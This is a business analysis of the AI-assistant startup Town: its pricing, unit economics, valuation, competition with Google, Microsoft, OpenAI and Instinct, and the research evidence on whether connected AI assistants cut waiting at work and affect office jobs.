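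A fairer measure would follow everyone who signed up in a given week and count how many were paying two, six and 12 months later. The longer periods matter because Town's most popular price seems to be for an annual subscription, paid upfront without refunds. Someone who bought one in July 2026 and stopped using it in August would still count towards ARR until July 2027.

Greze told Platformer in August that net revenue retention was "really high", but he gave no number. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now, including upgrades, with what the same group paid earlier. If ten companies each paid $100 a month, two left and the other eight now pay $150, it is 120%. Companies usually measure it over a year, and Town had been public for about two months.

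### What customers pay

Town's *Plans and pricing* lists five plans for individuals. Each paid plan includes a monthly allowance of credits, which a Townie uses as it answers questions and runs routines. The last two columns show what a credit costs within the allowance and beyond it.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Cost per included credit | Cost per extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
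| Free | $0 | None, but 30 chat messages | – | Not sold |
| Starter | $15 | 1,250 | 1.2 cents | Not sold |
| Pro | $49 | 5,000 | 1.0 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Power | $99 | 12,000 | 0.8 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Power Plus | $199 | 40,000 | 0.5 cents | 3.2 cents |

These prices require annual billing for the three most expensive plans. Toolradar's *Town Pricing 2026* (2026), a software comparison page, listed the same prices on 25 October. In August, Greze told Platformer that most people paid $49 to $59 a month. Most were probably on Pro, paying $49 with annual billing or $59 with monthly billing. Lindy, which Sacra calls the closest startup to Town, charges roughly $50 to $200, so Town's prices are typical for this kind of product.

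Extra credits are expensive enough that regular heavy users should upgrade. A Pro customer who needs 1,140 more credits a month would pay about $50 for them, but could get 7,000 more by spending that $50 on an upgrade to Power. Town itself says that steady extra use is a sign to upgrade. It sets the limit on extra spending at $0 by default, so customers aren't charged for extra credits unless they raise it. But the pricing page doesn't show how many credits a typical task uses, so new customers have to learn this during their seven-day trial of Pro.

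Townies can work with each other only on Pro or above, or on a paid team plan. Town's main new feature could bring in a good deal of money, since Maya and Omar would presumably both need to pay before their Townies could discuss a discount. But the high price may also slow adoption. A 50-person company would pay $29,400 a year to put everyone on Pro, including those who would seldom use it.

The Team plan deals with part of this problem by pooling credits. Each seat adds 6,000 credits a month to a shared pool, so a team of ten would have 60,000. That is enough if eight people use 2,000 each and the other two use 20,000 each. With separate allowances, the two heavy users would exceed theirs by a total of 28,000 credits, and the customer would owe an extra $1,064 at the plan's rate of 3.8 cents per credit. Pooling helps customers, but it lets them use credits that would otherwise have expired,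 and Town has to pay for the work.

Town appears to have changed its other team plan recently. In June Sacra described a Business plan with one large pool of credits rather than per-seat pricing, and in October Toolradar still listed it, with 160,000 credits. Town's page now lists Team Plus instead, with 18,000 credits per seat. With per-seat pricing, Town earns more as a company adds people, but companies have less reason to add people who would use a Townie only occasionally.

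New teams can also start for free, and their members can share routines and skills while staying on their own plans. This makes the ninefold growth in paying teams somewhat more meaningful, because these companies chose to pay for shared credits when they could have used the sharing features for free.

### What a new user costs

Town spends a lot on new users before it knows whether they will pay. Greze told Platformer that building a new user's profile can cost about $100 over the first two weeks. That is roughly two months of a typical subscription, at $49 to $59 a month, and it doesn't include the cost of the Townie's everyday work. The expensive part happens in the background during the first week, while new users are on their free trial.

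Paying customers therefore have to cover the cost of everyone who tries Town and leaves. If one sign-up in four pays, the cost per paying customer is

$100 / 0.25 = $400,

or about seven to eight months of subscription. If only one in ten pays, the cost rises to $1,000, or 17 to 20 months. Town hasn't published the real share. A customer on the $15 plan would need more than two years to bring in even $400.

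The $100 is near the upper end, though, and Greze said Town doesn't intend to spend that much on everyone. It could build a basic profile first and the full one only for people who keep using the product. If Town spent an average of $40 per sign-up and one in four paid, the cost per paying customer would be $160, or about three months.

Running costs make the wait longer. Sacra explains that a single task may require several calls to a language model, a web search and other software, while each extra use of traditional software costs almost nothing. If these costs took half of each subscription, Town would need 14 to 16 months to recover $400 and would lose money on a customer who left after a year.

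Credits limit this risk because heavy users pay more, but the biggest plans may leave little profit. If each credit cost Town half a cent, for example, a Pro customer who used the whole allowance would cost the company $25, leaving $24 of their payment. A Power Plus customer would cost $200, a dollar more than they paid. Most customers probably leave some credits unused, but those on the $199 plan are likely to use a larger share than most.

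Cheaper models would help a great deal. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply for several years, and Town chooses the model for each task, so it can move simple tasks to cheaper ones. Greze said that models had been good enough for this kind of work only since November 2025, so Town has had to use fairly recent models, which tend to cost more. If the cost of a full profile fell from $100 to $25 and only one sign-up in four paid, that customer's payments would cover all four profiles in about two months.

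Town may not keep all of the savings. Greze says he wants to charge less but can't because of the cost of running the product. Customers may also expect their Townies to use the newest models and do more, and rivals that bundle assistants with other software may force Town to lower its prices.

### What the investors are betting on

The investors' main argument is that Town becomes more useful the longer someone uses it, so customers will stay and spend more. In Forerunner's *The Most Valuable Thing AI Can Learn is You*, an investor at the firm says they had more than 20 routines running after a month and now send 80% of the emails their Townie drafts, with few changes. The investor expects the gap between a Townie someone has used for six months and any new tool to keep widening. Rampell and Moore similarly expect the winning assistant to be the one people trust most with their context,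 rather than the one with the most features.

If this is right, Town could reach the revenue it needs. At Glean's multiple of 36, a $1 billion valuation requires ARR of about $28 million, or some 47,000 people paying $49 a month. At Genspark's multiple of 8, it requires $125 million, or about 213,000 people. If Town had $4 million in October and continued to grow fourfold every three months, it would pass $28 million in just over four months and $125 million in less than eight. Such growth rarely lasts, because a company first reaches the people who are easiest to win over. Meeting these targets would also only justify the price investors have already paid, so they are hoping for much more.

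Greze told Lazarus that the real prize was "a trillion-plus in revenue" from the world's billion or more knowledge workers. With a billion customers, that would require about $1,000 a year from each, well above the $588 that Pro costs. Many of these workers live in countries where that is a large part of a month's pay, or more. But venture investors don't need this outcome to be likely. A 5% chance that Town becomes worth $20 billion is worth $1 billion, before allowing for the shares it will sell in later rounds.

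The biggest doubt is who the early customers are. Renbarger and Newcomer remarked that venture capitalists seemed to be the power users, and other evidence fits this. The Forerunner investor uses Town to find deals and manage the firm's portfolio. AI新榜 cites a report in the business magazine Inc. that Town spread "like wildfire" inside Andreessen Horowitz. About 1,700 Pro subscribers produce $1 million of ARR, so a few hundred investors and founders in the same circles could account for a noticeable part of Town's early revenue. But there are far too few of them to supply the 47,000 or 213,000 subscribers Town would need.

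Town has other kinds of customers, including the Australian plumbers and many parents. Greze told Platformer that executive assistants are probably among Town's three biggest groups of fans, and that one mother considered Town worth $600 a year because it saved her more time than her monthly $75 manicure. These people are more like the broad market Town needs, but Greze didn't say how many of them pay.

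The Chinese reviewer's experience suggests one limit on that market. Their Gmail account contained mostly newsletters, notifications and advertising, so their Townie couldn't work out what they did for a living. It was still good at tidying an inbox of more than 4,700 emails, and the reviewer was pleased with it. But people who do most of their work outside email would give a Townie much less to learn from, and might see little reason to move from the free plan to a $49-a-month plan.

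## Can Town compete with Google, Microsoft, the AI labs and other startups?

People willing to pay $49 a month for an AI assistant have alternatives to Town. Google and Microsoft, which hold its users' email, and the AI labs that supply its models all sell their own assistants. Town therefore has to outdo its suppliers, which can also raise its costs or limit what it can do.

Google and Microsoft control the APIs that Town uses to request data. Sacra warns that they might narrow the permissions, cap the number of requests or change their rules for partners. A cap would hurt Town more than most companies, because a Townie searches Gmail afresh for each question. But these live searches don't need a stored copy of the data, which protects Town from another kind of restriction. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, stopped outside companies from copying Slack messages in bulk and storing them.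 This was a problem for Glean, which relies on a central index.

The labs have lower costs than Town. Suppose one user's tasks take $20 of AI a month at the prices OpenAI charges other companies, and half of that is OpenAI's profit. Town would pay $20, while OpenAI could do the same work in ChatGPT for $10. A lab could also reserve its best model for its own assistant. Town's access to models is safer than its access to email, since several labs compete to sell it models, while only Google can give it access to a Gmail account.

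### Superhuman and Notion

When Lazarus raised this risk, Greze replied that other companies have grown on top of larger platforms. Superhuman sells an email app that competes with Gmail, and Google hasn't locked it out. Notion has built hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue "on top of Google Docs". He added that even Google needs an open ecosystem to build a competing product.

Superhuman is the closer match because it also works on mail that Google holds. It is fair evidence that Google will tolerate a small rival for years. But Grammarly bought Superhuman in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M*, 2026), so its example is weak evidence that such a company can become very large on its own. Superhuman also began as a faster way to handle Gmail, which did Google little harm. A Townie does the job that Google wants Gemini to do, so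 Google has more reason to object to it.

Notion depends on Google much less than Town does. Notion stores its customers' pages itself, so customers could keep writing if Google cut Notion off, whereas a Townie without email would soon be out of date. Greze told Platformer that only about 1% of companies use something like Notion. Notion could therefore grow into a large business without taking many customers from Google.

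His point about openness is stronger. Gemini is more useful if it can read Slack or book a table through OpenTable, and if Google shut out other companies' assistants, those companies might shut out Gemini. But Town has nothing that Google needs for Gemini, so the risk of retaliation protects Town only if Google applies the same rules to everyone. A ban seems unlikely, partly because it would invite antitrust complaints. Google seems more likely to charge a fee for each request, which Town could struggle to pay because it may make little profit on its biggest plans.

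### The main rivals

Google and Microsoft may be able to compete with Town without restricting it, by including a good enough assistant in software that companies already pay for. Sacra's *Bundled Platforms Squeeze Standalone Assistants* argues that this puts pressure on Town's pricing, since Town sells a separate product that does many of the same jobs.

| Assistant | What it can reach | Price | Main users | Can different people's assistants work together? |
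|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Email, calendar, documents and more than 50 other apps | Free to $199 a month | Professionals and, since October, whole teams | Yes, from the $49 plan |
| Google's Gemini agents | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps and more than 40 Android apps | Some features come with Google Workspace | Consumers and companies that use Google | Unclear |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outlook, Teams and a company's other Microsoft data | Launched at $30 a month on top of Microsoft 365 | Companies that use Microsoft | Unclear |
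| ChatGPT | Gmail, Outlook, Teams, Google Drive and other accounts the user connects | Free, with paid plans | Almost anyone | Unclear |
| Claude Cowork | Files on the user's computer and connected apps | Launched for paying Claude subscribers | Office workers | Unclear |
| Lindy | Email, calendar, meetings and texts | About $50 to $200 a month | Professionals | Unclear |
| Instinct | Email, messages, calendar and documents, plus screen, sound and location with permission | Free, by invitation | Busy, well-off consumers | Yes, between trusted friends and coworkers |

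Sacra doesn't describe a feature like Town's in Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT or Lindy, but this is weak evidence that they lack one. Google designed the A2A standard, so it should be able to connect its users' assistants to each other.

Google looks like Town's most dangerous rival. In May 2026 it announced Gemini Spark, an agent that summarises the inbox, sends briefings and asks for approval before acting, much like Town's most popular routines. Gemini had more than a billion monthly users by August, according to Sacra. If 1% of them started using Spark for their email, it would have 10 million email users, about 250 times as many users as Town seems to have had in late July.

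Microsoft competes for a different group of customers. Copilot can draw on data from across a company and fits the company's existing IT security rules. In June, Town's setup began with a Google account, and Sacra thought full support for Outlook and Teams would let Town reach a large share of companies. Until Town offers that support, Copilot will win many of these companies without competition from Town.

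Greze thinks ChatGPT is less of a threat than it looks. People can use it on day one without connecting anything, which he believes is how it reached a billion users. He told Platformer that requiring people to connect their email and documents wouldn't fit OpenAI's business model, because much of ChatGPT's use is free and working through that data is expensive. But OpenAI can still offer those connections to people who pay. ChatGPT already connects to the main email and calendar services and runs tasks on a schedule. A determined user could probably build something like a Townie with these features. Town's advantage is that most people won't, and it would lose that advantage if OpenAI made the setup as easy as Town's.

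Greze told Platformer that basic features such as automatic replies, meeting preparation and scheduling feel novel now but will probably be "table stakes for everybody" in two years. If he is right, customers will need another reason to pay for Town in 2028.

### Instinct's free assistant

Instinct has raised about $1.35 billion in total, more than seven times as much as Town, without charging its users anything. Its 23-year-old founder, Noah Shinn, left university in 2023 and worked at the AI startup Sierra before starting the company. Instinct opened a private test version in February 2026, and seven months later investors valued it at $10 billion.

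Instinct's users call, text or email their assistant, as there is no app. The assistant has its own phone number and a computer in the cloud, where it opens websites and fills in forms as a person would. Huxiu's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview with Shinn, describes a couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis tournament and wanted the video. Instinct worked on the request for 18 hours, wrote to the organisers and got the file from the editing staff. Demand is high enough that someone paid $300 for an invitation on eBay.

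Shinn has ruled out advertising, because an agent that served advertisers would push people to buy things they don't need. Instinct plans to take a fee from the merchant when it books or buys something, as Apple Pay does. Its users' transactions are running at about $1 billion a year, roughly half of it travel, but the company hasn't started charging. At a fee of 3%, it would collect

$1 billion × 0.03 = $30 million a year.

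At Glean's multiple of 36, a $10 billion valuation requires about $278 million in revenue. To earn that, Instinct would need to take 28% of everything its users spend today, or 3% if they spent more than nine times as much. Shinn told the podcast that luxury hotels would pay 20% to 30% for a booking, but airlines and grocers won't. So the valuation depends on a lot of growth. Huxiu reports that Instinct has grown by 10% or 11% a day at its fastest, which would multiply its users about 17-fold in a month, and the company can't get computers quickly enough to serve them.

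Town charges its users. Greze told Platformer that this makes Town "beholden to you for the money", and that it doesn't sell recommendations. Charging merchants could create much the same conflict that Shinn wants to avoid. If two hotels both charge $400 a night, and one pays Instinct 25% while the other pays 5%, Instinct would earn $100 a night from the first and $20 from the second. It would then have a reason to prefer the first, even though its user might like it less. Sacra describes the plan as a "blanket" fee, and charging every merchant the same rate would remove this problem. But Instinct would still earn more from a more expensive hotel, and nothing when it persuades someone to hold a video call instead of travelling.

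Subscriptions also create a conflict of interest, because Town earns more when a Townie uses more credits, but the customer can see and cap the bill. A subscription suits office work better, because a meeting briefing or a tidy inbox doesn't involve a purchase. Instinct has to cover the cost of such tasks with revenue from the minority of tasks that do. But Town's $49 price turns away many people who would try a free assistant.

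Instinct doesn't yet seriously compete with Town for teams. Sacra's *Instinct moving from B2C to prosumer* notes that its terms allow only personal use, so it doesn't need the security and permission systems that companies demand. Its terms also let it train models on users' data, according to SiliconANGLE, and SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that testers were alarmed about privacy. Shinn says his team is working on users' security concerns, and Sacra describes a "Vault" for sensitive material, whose contents Instinct doesn't use for training.

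The boundary between the two products may not last, though. Dotson describes a "trust network" through which one person's Instinct can make plans and exchange PDFs and spreadsheets with the assistants of friends and coworkers. Instinct has over $1 billion to spend, so it could afford to build a version for companies. It also has to defend its own market, because Meta launched a similar assistant called Muse in September, with a free tier and access through WhatsApp.

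### Is the moat multiplayer?

Greze's answer to rivals with more money and data is that "the moat is multiplayer". In business, a moat is something that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. He means that Town will be hard to replace once many people's Townies work together.

This relies on a network effect, which is a product's gain in value to each user as more people use it. A telephone is useless to someone who has the only one. Part of the appeal for investors is how quickly the number of possible connections grows. In a group of n people, each can pair up with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice:

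5 people: 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs

50 people: 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs.

A company of 50 has ten times as many people as a company of five, but more than 120 times as many pairs of people. If every pair were equally valuable, the larger company would get far more from each subscription.

But most pairs of colleagues seldom work together. If each person works closely with eight others, a company of 50 has 200 such pairs and a company of 500 has 2,000. The value then grows only in proportion to the number of employees, and Maya gains little more once her eight closest colleagues have joined. This may understate the benefit a bit, because a Townie could be especially useful between people who rarely work together. Someone in a company of 500 often doesn't know who can answer a question about an old contract, and the assistants might find out.

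The network effect is also slow to start. If 25 of 50 employees have Townies that can work together, they form 300 pairs, only about a quarter of the number possible if everyone had one. Town slows this further by leaving the feature out of its free and $15 plans. A company relying on a network effect would normally want as many people as possible to join, even for free. Town may have decided that it can't afford to give the feature away, given what each user costs.

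A team of nine could therefore get most of the benefit without the rest of the company. This makes it easier for Town to sell, since it can start with one department, but a rival can later win over the same department without persuading everyone else.

### Beyond one company, and between different assistants

The network effect is probably weaker between companies. Townies can email and text customers who don't use Town, so a customer gets an answer from Maya's Townie without paying for anything. That makes Town useful from the first day but gives the customer little reason to sign up. In contrast, a messaging app that both people must install gains users when existing users invite their contacts.

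Two companies that both used Town could do more, such as letting their Townies settle a delivery date directly. But they would also want to hide more from each other than colleagues do. Omar and Maya may disagree over a discount, but they work for the same company, while Maya and her customer are on opposite sides of the negotiation. Both companies would have good reason to tightly restrict what their Townies could do.

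Open standards could weaken the moat further. A Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, so email's network effect doesn't tie anyone to Google. If standards such as A2A let any assistant question any other, Omar could use Gemini while Maya kept her Townie. Their company might still prefer one product for everyone, because a shared message format doesn't determine who may approve what.

Town might gain from open connections between assistants. It has tens of thousands of users, so it has more to gain from reaching everyone on Gemini or Copilot than it has to lose by letting them in. The company with the largest network has the most to gain from keeping it closed, and Town is unlikely to be that company. It would also be hard for Greze to defend a closed network while relying on an open ecosystem to keep Town's access to Gmail. But the more open the connections between assistants become, the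 weaker multiplayer is as a moat.

The effort of moving everyone together may do more to keep teams from leaving. A company that moves 50 people to another product has to rebuild its shared workflows, set permissions again and retrain everyone, preferably at about the same time. This switching cost, the money, time and trouble of changing suppliers, doesn't depend on how many pairs of people work together.

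### Would customers take their context and leave?

Town's investors expect accumulated context to make switching harder for individuals as well. In the June press release, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, Rampell called this context the moat, "alongside a magical product experience".

Town's promise that customers own this context and can take it with them works against that. Switching between older software was often difficult even when customers could export their data, because a new program needed every field in the right place. Much of what Town records is plain language, such as "no meetings before 10am", which any good language model can read. If Town gives departing customers a complete file, a rival could probably use most of it the same day.

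For now, the promise threatens the moat less than it seems to, because Town's standard terms ban exporting the most valuable part. Town also makes it easier to come back than to switch to a competitor. According to Town's pricing page, customers who cancel move to the free plan and keep their history, and Town saves their routines and restores them if they resubscribe. The page doesn't mention an export option.

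Even without an export, the cost of switching may be modest. If someone has 20 routines and each takes ten minutes to rebuild elsewhere, the work takes a little over three hours, worth about $167 at $50 an hour. If software they already have includes an assistant they can use instead, they save $49 a month and recover that cost in less than four months. The new assistant would also be worse until it learned their habits, though it might learn much of what it needs in a few days.

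Portability could still be good for Town. A company that worries about tying itself to a two-year-old startup will be more willing to sign up if it can leave, and it may then stay because it likes the product. But investors would do better from customers who can't leave, so it's unclear whether Town will change its terms to match its promise.

### The case for an independent supplier

The best argument for Town is that it doesn't have to favour any one supplier's software or models. Many companies use Gmail for email, Slack for messages and Salesforce for customer records, and each of those suppliers wants its own assistant to be the main one. Google has little reason to make Gemini work as well with Outlook as with Gmail. Town has no email service to protect, so it can treat both services alike.

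Town can also choose among the labs' models. Dina reports that Town presents this as a way to avoid being locked into a single lab. A company that had standardised on ChatGPT or Claude would have to wait for its supplier to catch up, or pay for a second assistant, whenever another lab took the lead.

Being able to buy models from several labs is a real advantage, but Town isn't the only company that has it. Lindy and other startups can do the same, and Microsoft already offers Anthropic's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. In practice, Town seems to rely mainly on one provider. A customer that avoids being locked into OpenAI may also become dependent on Town instead.

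Kirsten Green, who founded Forerunner, told Lazarus that Town benefits from "just being focused" on one type of user. Forerunner profits if others believe this, but the claim has some merit. Google has to make Gemini suit a billion people, and Microsoft has to satisfy the IT departments of very large companies with Copilot, so neither can easily build its assistant around a recruiter or a plumber. Town's chances look best with small firms that use a mix of software and have nobody to set up an assistant for them. A bank that keeps everything in Microsoft 365 would have much less reason to pay for a second assistant.

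## Would connected assistants reduce waiting at work, and whose jobs would change?

Greze pitched Town to teams in the October announcement that Dina reported, saying that AI has already made individuals faster and can now do the same for groups. This implies that colleagues are now the bottleneck. If a proposal takes eight hours of work and 24 hours of waiting for other people, halving the work only cuts the total from 32 hours to 28 and raises the share spent waiting from 75% to 86%.

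### What a wait consists of

Waiting for a colleague can involve four steps: finding the right person, finding a fact, getting a decision and doing the task. For example, a customer asks Maya to renew an old contract on its original terms, and she doesn't know who agreed to them. A colleague tells her it was Omar. Omar asks which version the customer signed, Maya looks it up, and he approves the renewal. She then spends an hour drafting it.

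*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) found that office workers took 16.4 hours on average to reply to an email. The table applies that average to each of the four replies in Maya's example.

| Part of the wait | By email | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the person: the colleague's reply | 16.4 hours | Minutes |
| Finding the fact: Omar's question and Maya's answer | 32.8 hours | Minutes |
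| Getting a decision: Omar's approval | 16.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Doing the task: drafting the renewal | 1 hour | Minutes, plus Maya's check |
| Total | 66.6 hours | About 17 hours |

The example makes the assistants look more useful than they are, because three of the four replies only pass on information. If Maya had known whom to ask and had included the right version, she would have needed only Omar's decision. Her Townie could then have saved her little except the drafting, unless Omar had let his own Townie decide. Some of the wait is also useful, since Omar may want to think overnight or talk to his manager before deciding.

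### Faster email, but not faster replies

The reply times come from a six-month trial that randomly gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email, a substantial saving given the pre-trial average of 11.7 hours.

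Their colleagues hardly benefited. In an earlier version of the paper, regular users replied about half an hour sooner. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error makes an improvement of much more than an hour unlikely. These users answered about as many conversations as before and spent as long in meetings. The small change in reply times makes sense, because a reply that takes five minutes to write may arrive 16 hours later if its author was busy with something else, and if Copilot cuts the writing to two minutes, the colleague waits only three minutes less.

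The trial therefore supports Town's view that faster individuals don't automatically make a faster team. It provides much less evidence about whether Town's assistants would solve that problem, because Copilot helped people while they were working on their email, whereas a Townie might answer a colleague's question while its user is in a meeting.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they handled their inboxes, whereas shorter meetings require everyone to agree. Workers did use Copilot heavily to summarise meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion study, speculates that better meetings may have encouraged people to move more work into them, which would cancel out any time saved.

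Documents written by several people were an exception. Regular users finished these about 73 hours sooner, cutting a quarter from the usual 12 days, but were no faster with documents they wrote alone. They may have used Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits, which would be an example of AI finding facts. As Town would hope, the saving was larger for people with more colleagues who had Copilot (94 hours, compared with 32), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data on shared documents came from fewer than 2,000 workers. Even in the group with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had the tool on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team adopts it.

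AI can also reduce waiting by making a colleague unnecessary. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, which *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) summarises, individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a two-year study in which software developers who used AI to complete their code did more coding and less project management. The researchers interpreted this as a move towards working independently. If the same happens in other offices, people will wait less but have less reason to pay for assistants that communicate with each other.

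### Where the saved time goes

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark and linked their answers to official records. The survey covered 11 occupations, including office clerks and customer support. They compared changes in pay and working hours between people who took up chatbots and similar people who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they detected no difference and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

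TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reports that the 2025 version of the study found a saving of only 2.8% of working hours, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on work that didn't exist before, including checking what the AI had written.

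Pay and hours don't measure output, so it could have risen without showing up in these records. But the results give little support to the idea that faster individuals had transformed their workplaces by the end of 2024.

Greze's estimate is also modest. He estimates that AI affects 10 to 20% of office toil, and he told Platformer that it hasn't changed work very much outside coding, customer support and a few creative fields. If half of a 40-hour week is toil, that is two to four hours. Halving the time those tasks take would save one to two hours a week, close to what both studies found. Greze sells the product, so he had no obvious reason to choose a low number. However, both studies tested much weaker tools than today's agents, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

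Economists disagree about AI's effect on whole economies. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. In conference slides from March 2026 (*2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*), Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, was more positive, attributing strong productivity growth partly to AI. The two views are compatible if AI's contribution is small.

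### An agent that joined the team

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how a recent agent affects a whole team. The researchers' coworkers at Google had built an agent that joined a team's chats and documents and could act without being asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of them.

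It did remove some waits. People used it to keep track of changing projects, catch up on discussions and file bug reports, and one user called it a "lifesaver". When two people were dominating a chat channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded them to move to a side thread.

But it also wasted people's time. It once treated differences between versions of some documents as errors and commented on them, and many developers spent part of the next morning dealing with the notifications. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It also proposed meetings to people who were happily discussing something in chat. One participant pointed out that somebody then had to decline a meeting neither person had wanted.

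The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews can't show how common these problems were. No one measured whether the teams waited less, either. A Townie should be less prone to some of these mistakes because it works for one person who can correct it. But when several people bring Townies into the same thread, each could add its own comments and suggestions.

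### Cheap questions and longer queues

The effort of writing to Omar stops people from asking him things they could find out themselves. If a Townie can ask on their behalf in a second, he may get many more requests, which matters a great deal if he is already busy.

Say that Omar can decide ten requests a day on average and receives eight. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time until he decides:

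1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 days.

If requests rise to 9.5 a day, it becomes

1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 days.

So 19% more requests make the average wait four times as long. Townies could prevent this by preparing the requests better. If Omar could then decide 12 a day, the wait would be 1 / (12 − 9.5) = 0.4 days, slightly shorter than at the start. The wait gets shorter only if the assistants raise the number of requests Omar can decide each day by more than they raise the number he receives. Omar could also clear his queue by approving requests without reading them, but that would defeat the purpose of asking him.

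Some data suggest that AI users end up with more messages. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time on email rose by 104% and their time on chat and messaging by 145%. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, also reports that AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day.

These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as people starting to use AI when they take on a busier job. The Copilot trial found that time on email fell, and it is much more reliable evidence of the effect on a single user because it used random assignment. But few of those users' colleagues had Copilot, so the trial would have missed most of the extra messages that arrive once everybody can write them quickly.

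The people colleagues consult most may also gain least. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial in Alibaba's customer service, found that an AI assistant sped up service and raised ratings overall. But the best workers, who were handling several chats at once, took longer to resolve customers' problems when they used it, and more of their customers immediately came back for help. They seem to have spent longer away from each chat. An expert like Omar might have the same trouble if his Townie keeps sending him other people's questions.

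### Executive assistants

Executive assistants spend much of their day on things other people are waiting for, such as a meeting time or a reply. Greze says they are among Town's keenest users because they dislike scheduling and expenses, and like getting a first draft in their boss's voice that they only have to adjust. But he concedes that one executive assistant may come to support three people instead of the usual two, in which case companies would need fewer of them.

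For a company with 600 executives who each share an assistant, the numbers are

600 / 2 = 300 assistants before

600 / 3 = 200 assistants after.

If demand stayed constant, moving from two executives per assistant to three would eliminate a third of the jobs. That would require a large time saving, because each executive would get a third less of the assistant's time. In Greze's example, an assistant saves 20% of the week, which is enough to support 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 executives. The company would then need 240 assistants, a fifth fewer.

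Higher demand could offset the loss. If an assistant costs $90,000 a year, sharing one among three executives instead of two reduces the cost for each from $45,000 to $30,000, so some managers who have no assistant now might get one.

| People with an assistant | Assistants needed, at three people each | Change from 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (no growth) | 200 | −33% |
| 750 (25% more) | 250 | −17% |
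| 900 (50% more) | 300 | None |
| 1,050 (75% more) | 350 | +17% |

If the cost of a human assistant's help fell by a third, demand for it would have to rise by 50% to keep the same number of jobs. Expecting that seems optimistic, because managers who don't have an assistant could buy a Townie instead. A Townie costs $588 a year, about a fiftieth of the $30,000 they would pay for a share of a person's time. A human assistant can do much that a Townie can't, such as calming an angry board member or judging when to interrupt a meeting, but managers who have done without one until now may not need that enough to pay for it.

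Companies might also keep all 300 assistants and get more from them. Greze expects assistants to spend the time they save on more valuable work. The Danish workers who moved their saved time to other tasks mostly did something similar. This arrangement may not last once a company has to cut its budget.

Greze thinks an executive assistant's job is safer than a secretary's, presumably because more of a secretary's work is routine. He also mentions people who schedule surgery and remind patients about changes to their medication. If Town handles the reminders, they have more time to talk to frightened patients. That helps patients, but the jobs are safe only if the hospital is willing to pay for those conversations, and a hospital with three schedulers might decide that two are enough.

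Some early evidence on clerical jobs is encouraging. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation by December 2024, with moves into clerical work and IT support especially common. Chatbots may help people with little experience get these jobs, even if employers later need fewer people to do them.

Other workers may keep their jobs but spend more of their time supervising AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial with 647 of Alibaba's customer service workers. Those with an AI agent supervised it on the chats it could handle and dealt with the rest themselves. Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

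### White-collar jobs more widely

A company that needs fewer human assistants can stop replacing those who leave instead of dismissing anyone, which makes the effect of AI hard to see in any one company. Across the main US office industries, such as finance, information and business services, employment grew steadily in the 2010s but has fallen since late 2022, according to Axios's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), which the Burning Glass Institute summarises on its website. These industries produce over 40% of US GDP, and their output is still growing with fewer people.

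AI is only one of several causes of the decline. Companies have also been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so something else almost certainly started the decline. In March 2026, Levanon described AI as just "starting to eliminate office jobs".

The Danish study gives another reason for doubt. Employment of young workers also fell in Denmark's most exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. If AI were replacing these workers directly, those firms should have cut more of their jobs than other firms did. But the Danish data end in 2024, before agents could do much office work alone, so AI may well have contributed more to the US decline since then.

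Town itself is far too small to have made a difference. If each of its roughly 40,000 users in July had saved two hours of a 40-hour week, the total would equal the work of 2,000 people.
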